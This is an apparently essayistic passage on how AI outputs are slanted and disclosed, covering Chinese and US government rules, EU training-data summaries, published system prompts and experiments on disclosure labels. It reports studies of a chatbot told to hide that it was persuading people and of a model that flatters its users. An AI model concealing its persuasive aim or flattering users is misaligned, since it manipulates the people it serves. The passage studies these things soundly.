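All these people work within limits that governments set. Under China's Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, companies that offer these services to the public must uphold "core socialist values" and must not generate content that undermines state power or national unity.

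In February 2024, officials turned these broad phrases into numbers in a technical standard. Developers must reject a source of training text if more than 5 percent of it is illegal or "unhealthy". They must also keep a bank of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95 percent of them. It may refuse no more than 5 percent of a second bank, which includes questions about China's political system and history. So a developer can't comply by building a model that avoids politics, because the model has to answer some political questions acceptably.

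There is some evidence that the rules affect models. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek repeated inaccurate Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models it tested. The Center was judging a rival country's products, and its comparison can't separate the effect of the rules from other influences, such as a larger share of Chinese text in training. DeepSeek lets anyone download and modify its models, and the American company Perplexity retrained one to answer questions on about 300 topics that China censors, so another company could partly undo the state's choice.

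### The American order and its exception

The US federal government has tried to influence the political slant of AI models mainly through what it buys. President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), on 23 July 2025. In it, he wrote that the government should hesitate to regulate models in the private market but is obliged not to buy ones that sacrifice accuracy to "ideological agendas".

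The order's best example is a model that changed the race or sex of the Founding Fathers, Vikings and the Pope in pictures. This is clearly an error if the user wants to see the Founding Fathers as they were, because an accurate picture would have been better and no harder to make. A government can reasonably refuse to pay for a tool that does this. But the example is a poor guide to harder requests, such as a picture of "a doctor", where no historical record determines the person's race.

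Under the order, agencies may buy only language models built according to two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, truth-seeking, requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity", and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, requires models to be nonpartisan tools that don't manipulate responses in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's outputs unless those judgements are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user".

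That exception makes the second principle much milder than the order's title suggests. Users can get a partisan speech by asking for one, and developers can apparently build in a slant as long as users can easily find out about it. Vendors can meet the order's transparency requirement by disclosing a system prompt, a specification or test results, and agencies should avoid demanding a model's weights, the internal numbers that training produces. The principle therefore mainly targets slant that developers deliberately build in and hide, and doesn't require neutrality in origin.

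The word "intentionally" leaves a gap, because most of the ways a reply about rent control could end up lopsided are unintentional. The more general requirement for "neutral, nonpartisan tools" may cover an accidental lean, but then it is unclear why the order mentions intention at all. It is also unclear who must be able to see what a vendor discloses. A vendor could disclose its judgements by sending its system prompt to a purchasing officer, who files it, and a clerk who uses the model every day still couldn't read them.

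### What agencies have to ask for

In December 2025, the director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the president, issued instructions for carrying out the order. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) directs agencies to put both principles into every new contract for a language model and to update their purchasing policies by 11 March 2026. The memo, M-26-04, exempts national security systems but encourages agencies to apply the rules there too. It expires after two years unless OMB extends it. In May 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) passed the requirements on to its own staff.

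Vought set out a minimum list of documents that agencies must request and an enhanced list for cases where they need more.

| What the agency requests | List | Whose choices it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable use policy | Minimum | The developer's, about permitted uses |
| Model, system or data card (a summary of training, risks and test scores) | Minimum | The developer's, in outline |
| Tutorials and guides for users | Minimum | Hardly anyone's |
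| A way for users to report outputs that break the principles | Minimum | Nobody's directly |
| Training measures that affect accuracy, system prompts, content filters, and attempts to provoke biased outputs | Enhanced | Those of trainers and system prompt writers |
| Training outside the United States, and changes to satisfy other governments | Enhanced | Those of foreign developers and states |
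| Results and methods of bias tests, and benchmark scores | Enhanced | Test designers' |
| Controls such as extra instructions, tools for comparing models, and source citations | Enhanced | Those of the agency's own staff |
| Changes by a reseller | Enhanced | The deploying company's |

System prompts are only on the enhanced list, although they appear first in the order among the documents vendors could disclose. An agency that requests only the minimum may never see one. Neither list contains a specific request for the sources of training text, an omission Hickok criticises. Vendors can answer the request for a card with generic statements, and she notes that the card for xAI's Grok 4.1 doesn't contain the word "bias".

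Vought sensibly leaves room for judgement about when neutrality matters. For a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents, for example, he says truth-seeking is likely to matter more than ideological neutrality. He also suggests that agencies may want more documents for models the public will use.

### From "unbiased" to "reasonable efforts"

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for much of the government, spent most of 2026 writing a standard contract clause. Its June draft included the unbiased AI principles and a ban on embedding "partisan or ideological judgments", and companies objected strongly. In Will's *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (2026), the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, a trade group, argues that contractors who only operate someone else's model can't "guarantee model neutrality".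 Palantir called it irrational to hold a platform provider responsible for everything a third party's model does. Nvidia objected that the duties could also fall on publishers of open models who never deal with the government.

These objections are convincing within their scope. A reseller can control its own system prompt but not the raters who trained the model two companies earlier in the supply chain. Because the model's replies involve chance, even the developer can't guarantee that every one will be balanced.

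GSA conceded much of this. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the phrase "unbiased AI principles" has mostly disappeared from the final clause, effective from 19 October 2026. Contractors must instead use "reasonable efforts" to make a model prioritize "accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity" when it answers factual questions, and the model must acknowledge uncertainty. The duty now concerns the contractor's conduct rather than the model's results, so one lopsided reply about rent control doesn't by itself break the contract. If the government ends a contract because of the contractor's failings, the contractor's bill for removing the model is also limited to 25 percent of the affected order.

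But the government kept considerable power. It can run automated tests for "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content, and other factors determined by the Government", and can suspend use of a model at any time. In the June draft, a suspension would have lasted only until the contractor fixed the problem. Contractors must give notice within seven days of any material change that materially increases bias in a model's outputs, weakens its safeguards or makes it less truthful. They have 72 hours to report a material violation of the clause, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, from the law firm Wiley.

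The seven-day rule may be hard to apply. Suppose an update makes a model more likely to present both sides of a question, but also makes its persuasive essays for one party slightly weaker than those for the other. Measured bias would fall under the Washington Post's test but rise under Anthropic's. Without an agreed test, a contractor has to guess whether the government would count the update as an increase in bias.

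The Pentagon kept the term "unbiased AI principles" in the same month that another part of the government largely dropped it. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes a memo of 20 October by John Tenaglia, who directs the Pentagon's contracting policy. Tenaglia reminded buyers that compliance with Trump's order and the OMB memo is mandatory, and gave them three templates for enforcing the principles: a form for choosing which documents a purchase requires, instructions for vendors, and contract language. Buyers can adapt all three to the risks of a particular purchase.

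### Who checks the vendors

Hickok approves of the OMB memo's aim but thinks vendors have too much control over the evidence. Vendors choose and run many of the tests, and they can train a model to do well on a popular benchmark while problems remain elsewhere. An earlier OMB memo included independent evaluation, but the new one doesn't mention it for language models. When a user reports a bad output, the report usually goes to the vendor, which decides whether to act on it.

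She also objects that agencies have to revise existing contracts only "to the extent practicable". OMB wants the changes made before an agency extends a contract, but the extension can be a long way off. For instance, xAI signed an 18-month contract in September 2025 to supply Grok for 42 cents per agency.

GSA's right to run its own tests partly answers Hickok's criticism, but it worries other people. The privacy group EPIC (2026) and three other organisations had warned in August that officials who test models against undefined standards could pass or fail them for political reasons, and that developers might change their models to suit whoever is in office. In Will's *‘Hallelujah’* (2026), Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supports testing for bias but doesn't know what the final clause means by "unsolicited ideological content", and fears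 that officials could apply the label to whatever they dislike. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thinks the pared-back clause still leaves some room for political misuse, but less than the drafts did.

A vendor that tests its own model has a financial reason to pass it, and an administration has a political reason to fail a model that describes its record harshly. Outside testers would reduce both problems if they published their questions and grading rules before seeing the results, but someone would still have to choose the testers.

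### Is the order itself neutral?

TheGrio's *Trump signs executive order targeting his latest DEI victim* (2025) presents the order as part of a wider assault on diversity programmes. Trump's words fit that description. At the signing he said, "The American people do not want woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models", and in the order he called DEI one of the most "pervasive and destructive" ideologies. The order is therefore not neutral in origin or in content.

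The rule could still be neutral in treatment if officials applied it equally to every ideology. The words "such as DEI" allow for this, though Vought's restatement of the principle in the OMB memo is more even-handed because it omits them. A president can sign a fair purchasing rule even if his motive is dislike for one side.

The order's definition of DEI is harder to apply evenly because it includes the "incorporation of concepts" like unconscious bias and systemic racism. Researchers study whether employers discriminate without meaning to, which is partly a factual question. A model that accurately summarised their work would satisfy the truth-seeking principle but might break a strict reading of the neutrality principle.

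Hickok offers evidence that enforcement has been uneven. A coalition that includes her organisation warned OMB that Grok had produced conspiratorial content about South Africa and content that cast doubt on the number of people killed in the Holocaust. The administration still kept expanding its use of Grok, including on a Pentagon platform that more than 3 million people can access. Government versions of Grok may behave differently from the public one, and Hickok acknowledges that the public can't see them. A White House official had told senators that the repercussions for selling the government an untruthful model were "pretty harsh", but by March 2026 Hickok knew of no case in which the government had imposed any.

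### Who ought to choose

Developers will inevitably make many of the choices, because no regulator or committee could review every training example. Developers also understand their models best and can correct a bad instruction within days, as xAI did. People who dislike one developer's choices can switch to another model. But nobody elected these companies, and they have a commercial interest in how their models describe regulation, competitors and AI itself. Switching helps only people who notice a slant and have an alternative, and the tenant can't choose which model the housing office uses.

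Betz argues that contested value judgements in scientific advice belong to institutions that voters can hold to account. This is also the best case for letting elected governments choose what AI models leave out or stress. It works well for the government's own purchases, since a department that buys a model to draft its letters is entitled to decide how those letters should sound. It works much less well for models in general, because governments are parties to many of the disputes that models describe. An official who decides what counts as ideological content could influence how a model describes their own policies. If voters rely on the same model to judge the government, elections become a weaker check on such abuse.

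Letting users choose avoids much of this, since one person's choice mainly affects that person's answers. OpenAI gives another reason in a Model Spec passage that Mowshowitz quotes: a model that "privately decides" what someone really wants replaces that person's judgement with its own. But most people who ask about rent control don't request a viewpoint, so somebody has to set a default. Users also can't request an argument they have never heard of, and those who always request agreement may become more confident without being better informed.

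Members of the public could help set the default. OpenAI writes in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that it wants AI that more people can "access, understand, and help shape", and it has invited comments on the October edition. But most people who comment on such documents already have strong views or an interest in the outcome. A panel chosen to resemble the population would be more representative, and its members would not be running for office or selling a product.

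Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, tried something like this in 2023. They asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. Software sorted the participants into two groups by how they had voted, and the researchers kept proposals with high support in both, an idea close to Stray's equal approval. About half of the public's rules overlapped with Anthropic's own. The public's set put more weight on objectivity and included a rule favouring balanced information that reflects all sides. Anthropic then trained one small model on each set. The model trained on the public's rules showed less social bias in tests than the other and was about as good at language and mathematics.

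This is encouraging, but the researchers still had to merge similar proposals and rewrite them in a form suitable for training, so they still made some of the choices. A rule in favour of balance gets wide support partly because it is vague. It doesn't specify whether balance means equal space or space in proportion to the evidence, so it doesn't settle whether three sentences about landlords and one about tenants is balanced.

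A panel could answer that narrower question if its members saw several replies about rent control and an explanation of the trade-offs in each. Developers could then train models to follow the panel's answer unless a user explicitly asked for something else. This seems better than letting a company or a minister alone set the default, though a panel of Americans would have little authority over answers in France. The tenant would still depend on the housing office to disclose which folder of leaflets its chatbot had consulted.

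## How the choices could be disclosed

A good atlas map has a note in the margin, such as "Albers equal-area conic projection, standard parallels 29.5° and 45.5° N". From this, readers can learn that the map preserves relative areas and that its scale is exact along those two parallels. Anyone who knows the formulas can calculate the distortion everywhere else. Some mapmakers add a few of Tissot's ellipses so readers can see the distortion without calculating it.

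A note this short couldn't do the same for an AI output. Readers can work out how a map distorts each place from the name of its projection, but they can't work out what a model will write from its name, partly because its replies vary by chance. Cartographers also agree on how to measure an error in area, whereas a model can pass one test of political neutrality and fail another. A mapmaker normally knows which projection they used, but neither the housing office that runs a chatbot for tenants nor the chatbot's developer could write the whole note. The office doesn't know how the developer filtered the training text, and the developer doesn't know which leaflets the office uploaded.

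This comparison slightly overstates how much maps disclose, because a margin note covers only the projection. The maps of South Africa that left out Black townships could have named their projections correctly, and readers would still not have known that the townships were missing. With a summary, readers mostly need to know what the writer left out.

### Documents about the model

Developers describe their models in model cards and specifications, but many models don't have a card. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) cites an analysis of models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, in which only 44.2 percent had one.

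A specification is more useful to the tenant who asked about rent control. The tenant could learn from OpenAI's that the reply should be objective by default, and could complain if it wasn't. But a specification describes what the developer wants, so the tenant still couldn't learn from it how often the model complies, or why three of the reply's four sentences were about landlords.

The training text is harder to find out about, but the European Union has gone further than most governments to make developers disclose it. Its AI Act requires them to publish a summary of the content they used to train any general-purpose model they offer in the EU. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains the form they must fill in. They must name the large public datasets they used, list the top 10 percent of the websites they scraped,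 ranked by amount of content, and say whether they trained the model on users' conversations or on text from other models.

The form leaves a lot out. Developers don't have to reveal the exact mix of sources, and they report the amount of text in one of three bands. The middle band runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes), so the amount of training text for two models in that band could differ by a factor of 10,000. Developers only have to tick a box for text they license from publishers. They also don't have to describe how they selected data to make the model more capable, or what documents a model consults while it answers, such as the housing office's leaflets.

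The Commission designed the form largely for people who want to enforce their copyright or privacy rights. It also hoped that companies building on a model could use the summary to judge how diverse the training data was. With a full list of websites, a researcher could make a crude but useful check of that diversity by counting how many belong to landlords' associations and how many to tenants' unions.

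So far the large developers haven't made this possible. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) puts the model's training text in the top size band, above 10 trillion tokens, and names one dataset, the web archive Common Crawl. In the form's field for a list of websites, OpenAI gives categories such as "legal and government resources" and "region-specific portals". It may be relying on the Commission's notice, which describes the list as being in "summarised narrative form". OpenAI also says it filtered the text for quality and safety but doesn't say what counted as quality, so readers can't tell whether the filter favoured economists' writing over tenants'.

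The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin collects and grades these summaries. Its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported in August that no developer had named the specific websites it crawled. The researchers had trouble finding the documents, found some by accident, and concluded that most developers were trying to "box-tick" their way out of the obligation.

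By early December, the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 summaries and 46 models that seemed to need one but didn't have it. GPT-6 Astra's summary got a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and Claude Opus 5's got a C and a D+. The small developer Pleias got an A+ for both.

These grades mainly measure how well a developer filled in the form, not how much a reader can learn about a model's slant. For example, Bria AI's summary got a B+ and an A, even though Bria trains its image model only on licensed material and the form asks for hardly any detail about such material.

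The law seems to have had some effect. In January 2026 Blankvoort and colleagues found no summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI, and all six have published at least one since. On 2 August the EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce the rule, with fines of up to 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It sent developers its first formal questions three weeks later, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The office could use its enforcement power to insist on the list of websites.

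California has a similar law, with similar results so far. The law firm Goodwin (2026) reports that OpenAI's only disclosure about intellectual property was that its datasets include public domain material and material that may be under copyright.

### Documents about the product

The same model can behave differently in two products because their system prompts differ. Anthropic publishes dated versions of the prompt for its Claude apps, and *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* (Willison, 2026) describes software that compares each version with the last. The most prominent change between Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 was a long section on copyright. Anthropic also added an instruction that matters more for summaries, telling the model to keep caveats brief and to explain things with "a high-level summary" unless the user specifically wants depth.

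Someone who notices that Claude's explanations have become shorter can look up when the instruction changed and read its exact wording. They can't be sure the instruction is the cause, because Anthropic changed the model at the same time. This is still much better than an announcement that the product has improved.

Many of Claude's instructions remain unpublished. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company publishes one version of the core prompt for each current model, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. Chats with web search on use other versions. Claude is most likely to summarise current news from several sources in those chats, so readers can't see the instructions for the case that most resembles the fluoride overviews. Willison also found Claude following rules about ending conversations that weren't in the published prompt. Claude said these rules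 came from separate blocks of instructions that also covered web search and citations.

Companies that build on someone else's model can publish their own instructions too. The housing office could list the leaflets its chatbot uses and post a dated notice whenever it replaces one. This would take an employee a few minutes, and it might be more informative for a question about rent control than everything the developer publishes.

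### Notes on a single answer

A tenant who had read all these documents still wouldn't know what a particular reply had left out unless a disclosure came with that reply.

| Attached to the answer | What the reader learns | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Source links | Where the claims came from, if the links are right | Sources that the model found but didn't use |
| Note on omissions | Which views the writer knowingly left out | Omissions that nobody noticed |
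| Bias label | Which way somebody thinks the answer leans | The missing arguments, and the baseline for the judgement |
| Several summaries | How much the result depends on the criterion | Versions that nobody thought of making |

Source links are the most common form of disclosure, but they do little to show readers what was left out. Every link in the overview of fluoride's harms could have been correct, and a reader who followed them would still have found only more about harms.

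Fisher and colleagues call labelling an answer's bias "output transparency". The label "This answer leans towards landlords" would warn the tenant, but it wouldn't provide any arguments for the other side. Whoever writes the label also needs a view of what an unbiased answer would look like.

Offering several summaries avoids that problem and is the closest equivalent to Monmonier's advice not to rely on one map. The council could print both four-sentence summaries of its cycle lane consultation side by side. One would give a councillor roughly the right idea of the numbers, and the other would include the objection about disabled access. But the councillor would have to read twice as much, and two summaries wouldn't be enough for a topic with more than two reasonable criteria.

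### A disclosure statement for the cycle lane summary

Suppose the council publishes only the proportional summary, with three sentences in favour of the lane and one about parking. A full disclosure statement for it might look like this:

| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Criterion kept | Each view's share of the text is within ten percentage points of its share of the replies. |
| In favour of the lane | 70% of replies, 75% of the text |
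| Against, because of parking | 25% of replies, 25% of the text |
| Against, because of disabled access | 5% of replies, none of the text |
| View left out | Five residents say they would lose disabled access to their homes. |
| Who decided | The council's transport team chose the criterion and the length. A model sorted the replies into three views, and a council officer checked the sorting. |
| Other versions | The consultation page has a four-sentence summary that includes every view, an eight-sentence summary that includes every view and keeps this criterion, and all 100 replies. |

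Anyone with the replies can check the percentages. The line about who decided gives residents someone to complain to. It also separates the team's choice of criterion from the model's sorting, which might have put the baker who wanted a loading bay in the wrong group.

The line about the missing view is the most valuable. A councillor who reads it learns about the access problem, so disclosing the omission also partly repairs it.

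But the statement is longer than many four-sentence summaries. If the council has room for both, it could instead publish an eight-sentence summary, which would meet both of its criteria and leave much less to disclose. Writing the statement might persuade the team to do that. If space is short, as on a phone screen or a crowded agenda, the team can link to the statement and keep one line under the summary: "Leaves out five objections about disabled access."

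The council can write this statement because it has a fixed set of replies and has already counted them. A search engine that summarises the debate about raw milk has no such set, so nobody can say what percentage of all opinion about raw milk its summary covers. It could still disclose which pages it used, which of the main arguments on those pages it left out, and whether it had instructions to put safety warnings first.

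### Do disclosures change what readers think?

Much of the research is about labels that identify a text as AI-generated, which often reduce trust. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites 13 experiments with more than 3,000 participants in which people trusted content less after learning that AI was used. In *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025), health information had an average trust score of 3.67 when labeled as AI-generated and 3.80 when labeled as the work of human professionals. AI-generated text with the human label scored highest, at 3.92.

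*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports that labels made text seem less accurate, with no significant difference between one-sided and balanced texts. A fall in trust is useful only if readers become warier of one-sided texts in particular, because a reader who discounts both equally is no better at telling them apart.

Telling users what an operator wants its AI to do may inform them more than telling them it is an AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults discuss one of 60 policies with a chatbot that argued for it. The chatbot was told to use facts and evidence and to hide that it was trying to persuade. One group received no disclosure. A second saw a prominent label before and during the chat saying the content was AI-generated. A third saw the same label and the chatbot's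 actual instructions, including the position it would argue for.

| Disclosure | Average shift towards the policy (100-point scale) |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 points |
| AI label | 13.1 points |
| AI label and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 points |

The label made practically no difference, probably because participants already knew what it said. At least 98 percent of every group, including the one without a label, knew they had talked to a chatbot. But seeing the chatbot's instructions cut the shift in opinion by about half. The group that saw them also argued back more and was more aware afterwards that someone had tried to persuade them. The experiment can't separate the effect of learning the chatbot's position from the effect of learning that it had been told to hide its aim, which would alarm most people.

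This is encouraging for anyone who wants companies to publish system prompts, but being harder to persuade isn't always an improvement. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) reports an experiment in which ChatGPT, instructed to stay truthful, argued against economic beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. The 2,144 American participants each held at least one of these beliefs. Before the conversation, some read that ChatGPT's training data favoured sources from the opposing political side. The strongest version of this message added a picture of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, with a politician from the opposing party.

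Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. After the strongest warning, it fell by 0.86 points, or 28 percent less. Without a warning, 34.4 percent of people completely reversed their view, compared with 22.1 percent after the strongest warning. If the economists are right, people who saw the warning ended up worse informed than those who didn't.

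Democrats and Republicans received opposite warnings about the same model, so the experiment measures how people react to being told about a bias, whether or not the model has it. This is a reason to be careful with bias labels in particular, because labeling an answer "leans left" gives Republicans a reason to dismiss all of it, including the parts that are true. If a note describes a missing argument instead, they can add that argument to the answer.

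A warning can change what people think of a chatbot without making them much less likely to follow its advice. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested banners above a chat with a model that tended to flatter its users. Banners that warned about the flattery made the model seem slightly less objective, by about a tenth of a standard deviation, but had little effect on its influence. A banner that only identified the model as an AI had no significant effect even on how people saw the model.

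In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed 4,927 American adults text from Google's AI Overviews on nine topics, including gun control and vaccines, and varied what accompanied it. Source links increased trust by about as much when they were broken or invented as when they were valid. An explanation of how AI search works had no effect on trust on average. Coloured highlighting of the model's confidence reduced trust, even when it marked some passages as highly certain.

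*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) also found that citations raised trust, and that five citations raised it no more than one did. But readers trusted answers less when the citations were random. The two results may differ because an irrelevant source is easier to spot than a broken link with a plausible title. A link helps readers judge an answer only if they check it, although Li and Aral found that people clicked more and spent longer on the results when links were present.

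Opinion change and trust are indirect measures of whether a disclosure achieves its purpose. A more direct test would be to give one group the four-sentence summary of the consultation and another group the same summary with the council's statement, then ask both how many residents supported the lane and which objection the summary left out. If the statement works, the people who saw it should get more of these questions right, regardless of how it affects their trust in the council.

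### Objections to disclosure

A critic could object that a disclosure is another selective summary. Somebody had to decide that the EU's form would include questions about websites but not about the exact mix of data. Blankvoort and colleagues complain that the Commission settled the final form in private, so outsiders can't tell why it includes some questions and not others.

This objection isn't fatal, because a disclosure only has to be right about a few stated properties, not complete. The percentages in the council's statement can be exactly right however much else they leave out, and so can the name of a map projection.

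A more serious worry is that writers will disclose only what makes them look good. The transport team could announce that its summary met the ten-point criterion and never mention disabled access. A standard form makes this harder, especially if someone other than the writer designs it before seeing the summary. Its questions must also require answers that outsiders can check. In a Microsoft document that resembled the EU's form, Blankvoort and colleagues found that one answer about the use of public data was that Microsoft "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". A question that required a number or a list of names would have been much harder to evade.

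Another objection is that a model's account of its own reasons may be wrong. If a councillor asks the model why it left out disabled access, it might reply that the concern was raised too rarely to include. The model produces this plausible explanation in the same way as any other text, and it may not match what caused the omission. Willison has OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna summarise the changes to Claude's system prompts, mainly because Claude's prompt might influence what Claude wrote about it.

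The council's statement avoids this problem because none of it depends on the model's explanation. The transport team knows what criterion it chose, a simple program can count sentences, and an officer can check the sorting. A model's reports are more reliable when they describe text in its context, which is how Claude could describe instructions that Anthropic hadn't published. Even then, a model may misquote its instructions or have been told not to reveal them, as the chatbot in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment had been.

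People also ignore notices. In that experiment, 97.8 percent of those who saw only the AI label remembered it, so inattention doesn't explain why it failed. But the label was very prominent, and the researchers warn that even a disclosure that works may lose its effect once people have seen it many times. Most people will never open a list of training data, especially one that even specialists found by accident.

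Disclosures can help people who don't read them, as long as somebody does. Willison reads changes to system prompts and writes about them, and researchers in Dublin grade training summaries. If the council publishes its statement, one member of a disability group can spot the missing objection and raise it at the meeting. This works less well for a chatbot's private reply, which only the tenant will see. The most important disclosure should then be in the reply itself, in a sentence such as "this leaves out tenants who can afford to stay because of rent control".

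Finally, disclosure can become an excuse. President Trump's order on "woke AI" comes close to making it one, since it allows developers to build in a partisan judgement if it is readily accessible to the user. A council might similarly feel it had dealt with the access problem by admitting that it had left the problem out.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, however, found that people who saw the chatbot's instructions considered the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties than people who saw only the label. Those instructions included an order to conceal, so disclosing a milder choice might not provoke the same reaction. But the result suggests that honest disclosure can harm whoever makes it. That is a good argument for requiring disclosure from everyone, because under a voluntary system the most persuasive campaigns would be those with the most to hide, which would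 disclose the least.

Even when a choice is disclosed, the choice itself should meet a standard. If the council could have written a clearly better summary of the same length, it should publish that one, however openly it describes the first. If the transport team left out disabled access only because of a four-sentence limit it had set for its own convenience, it should change the limit.
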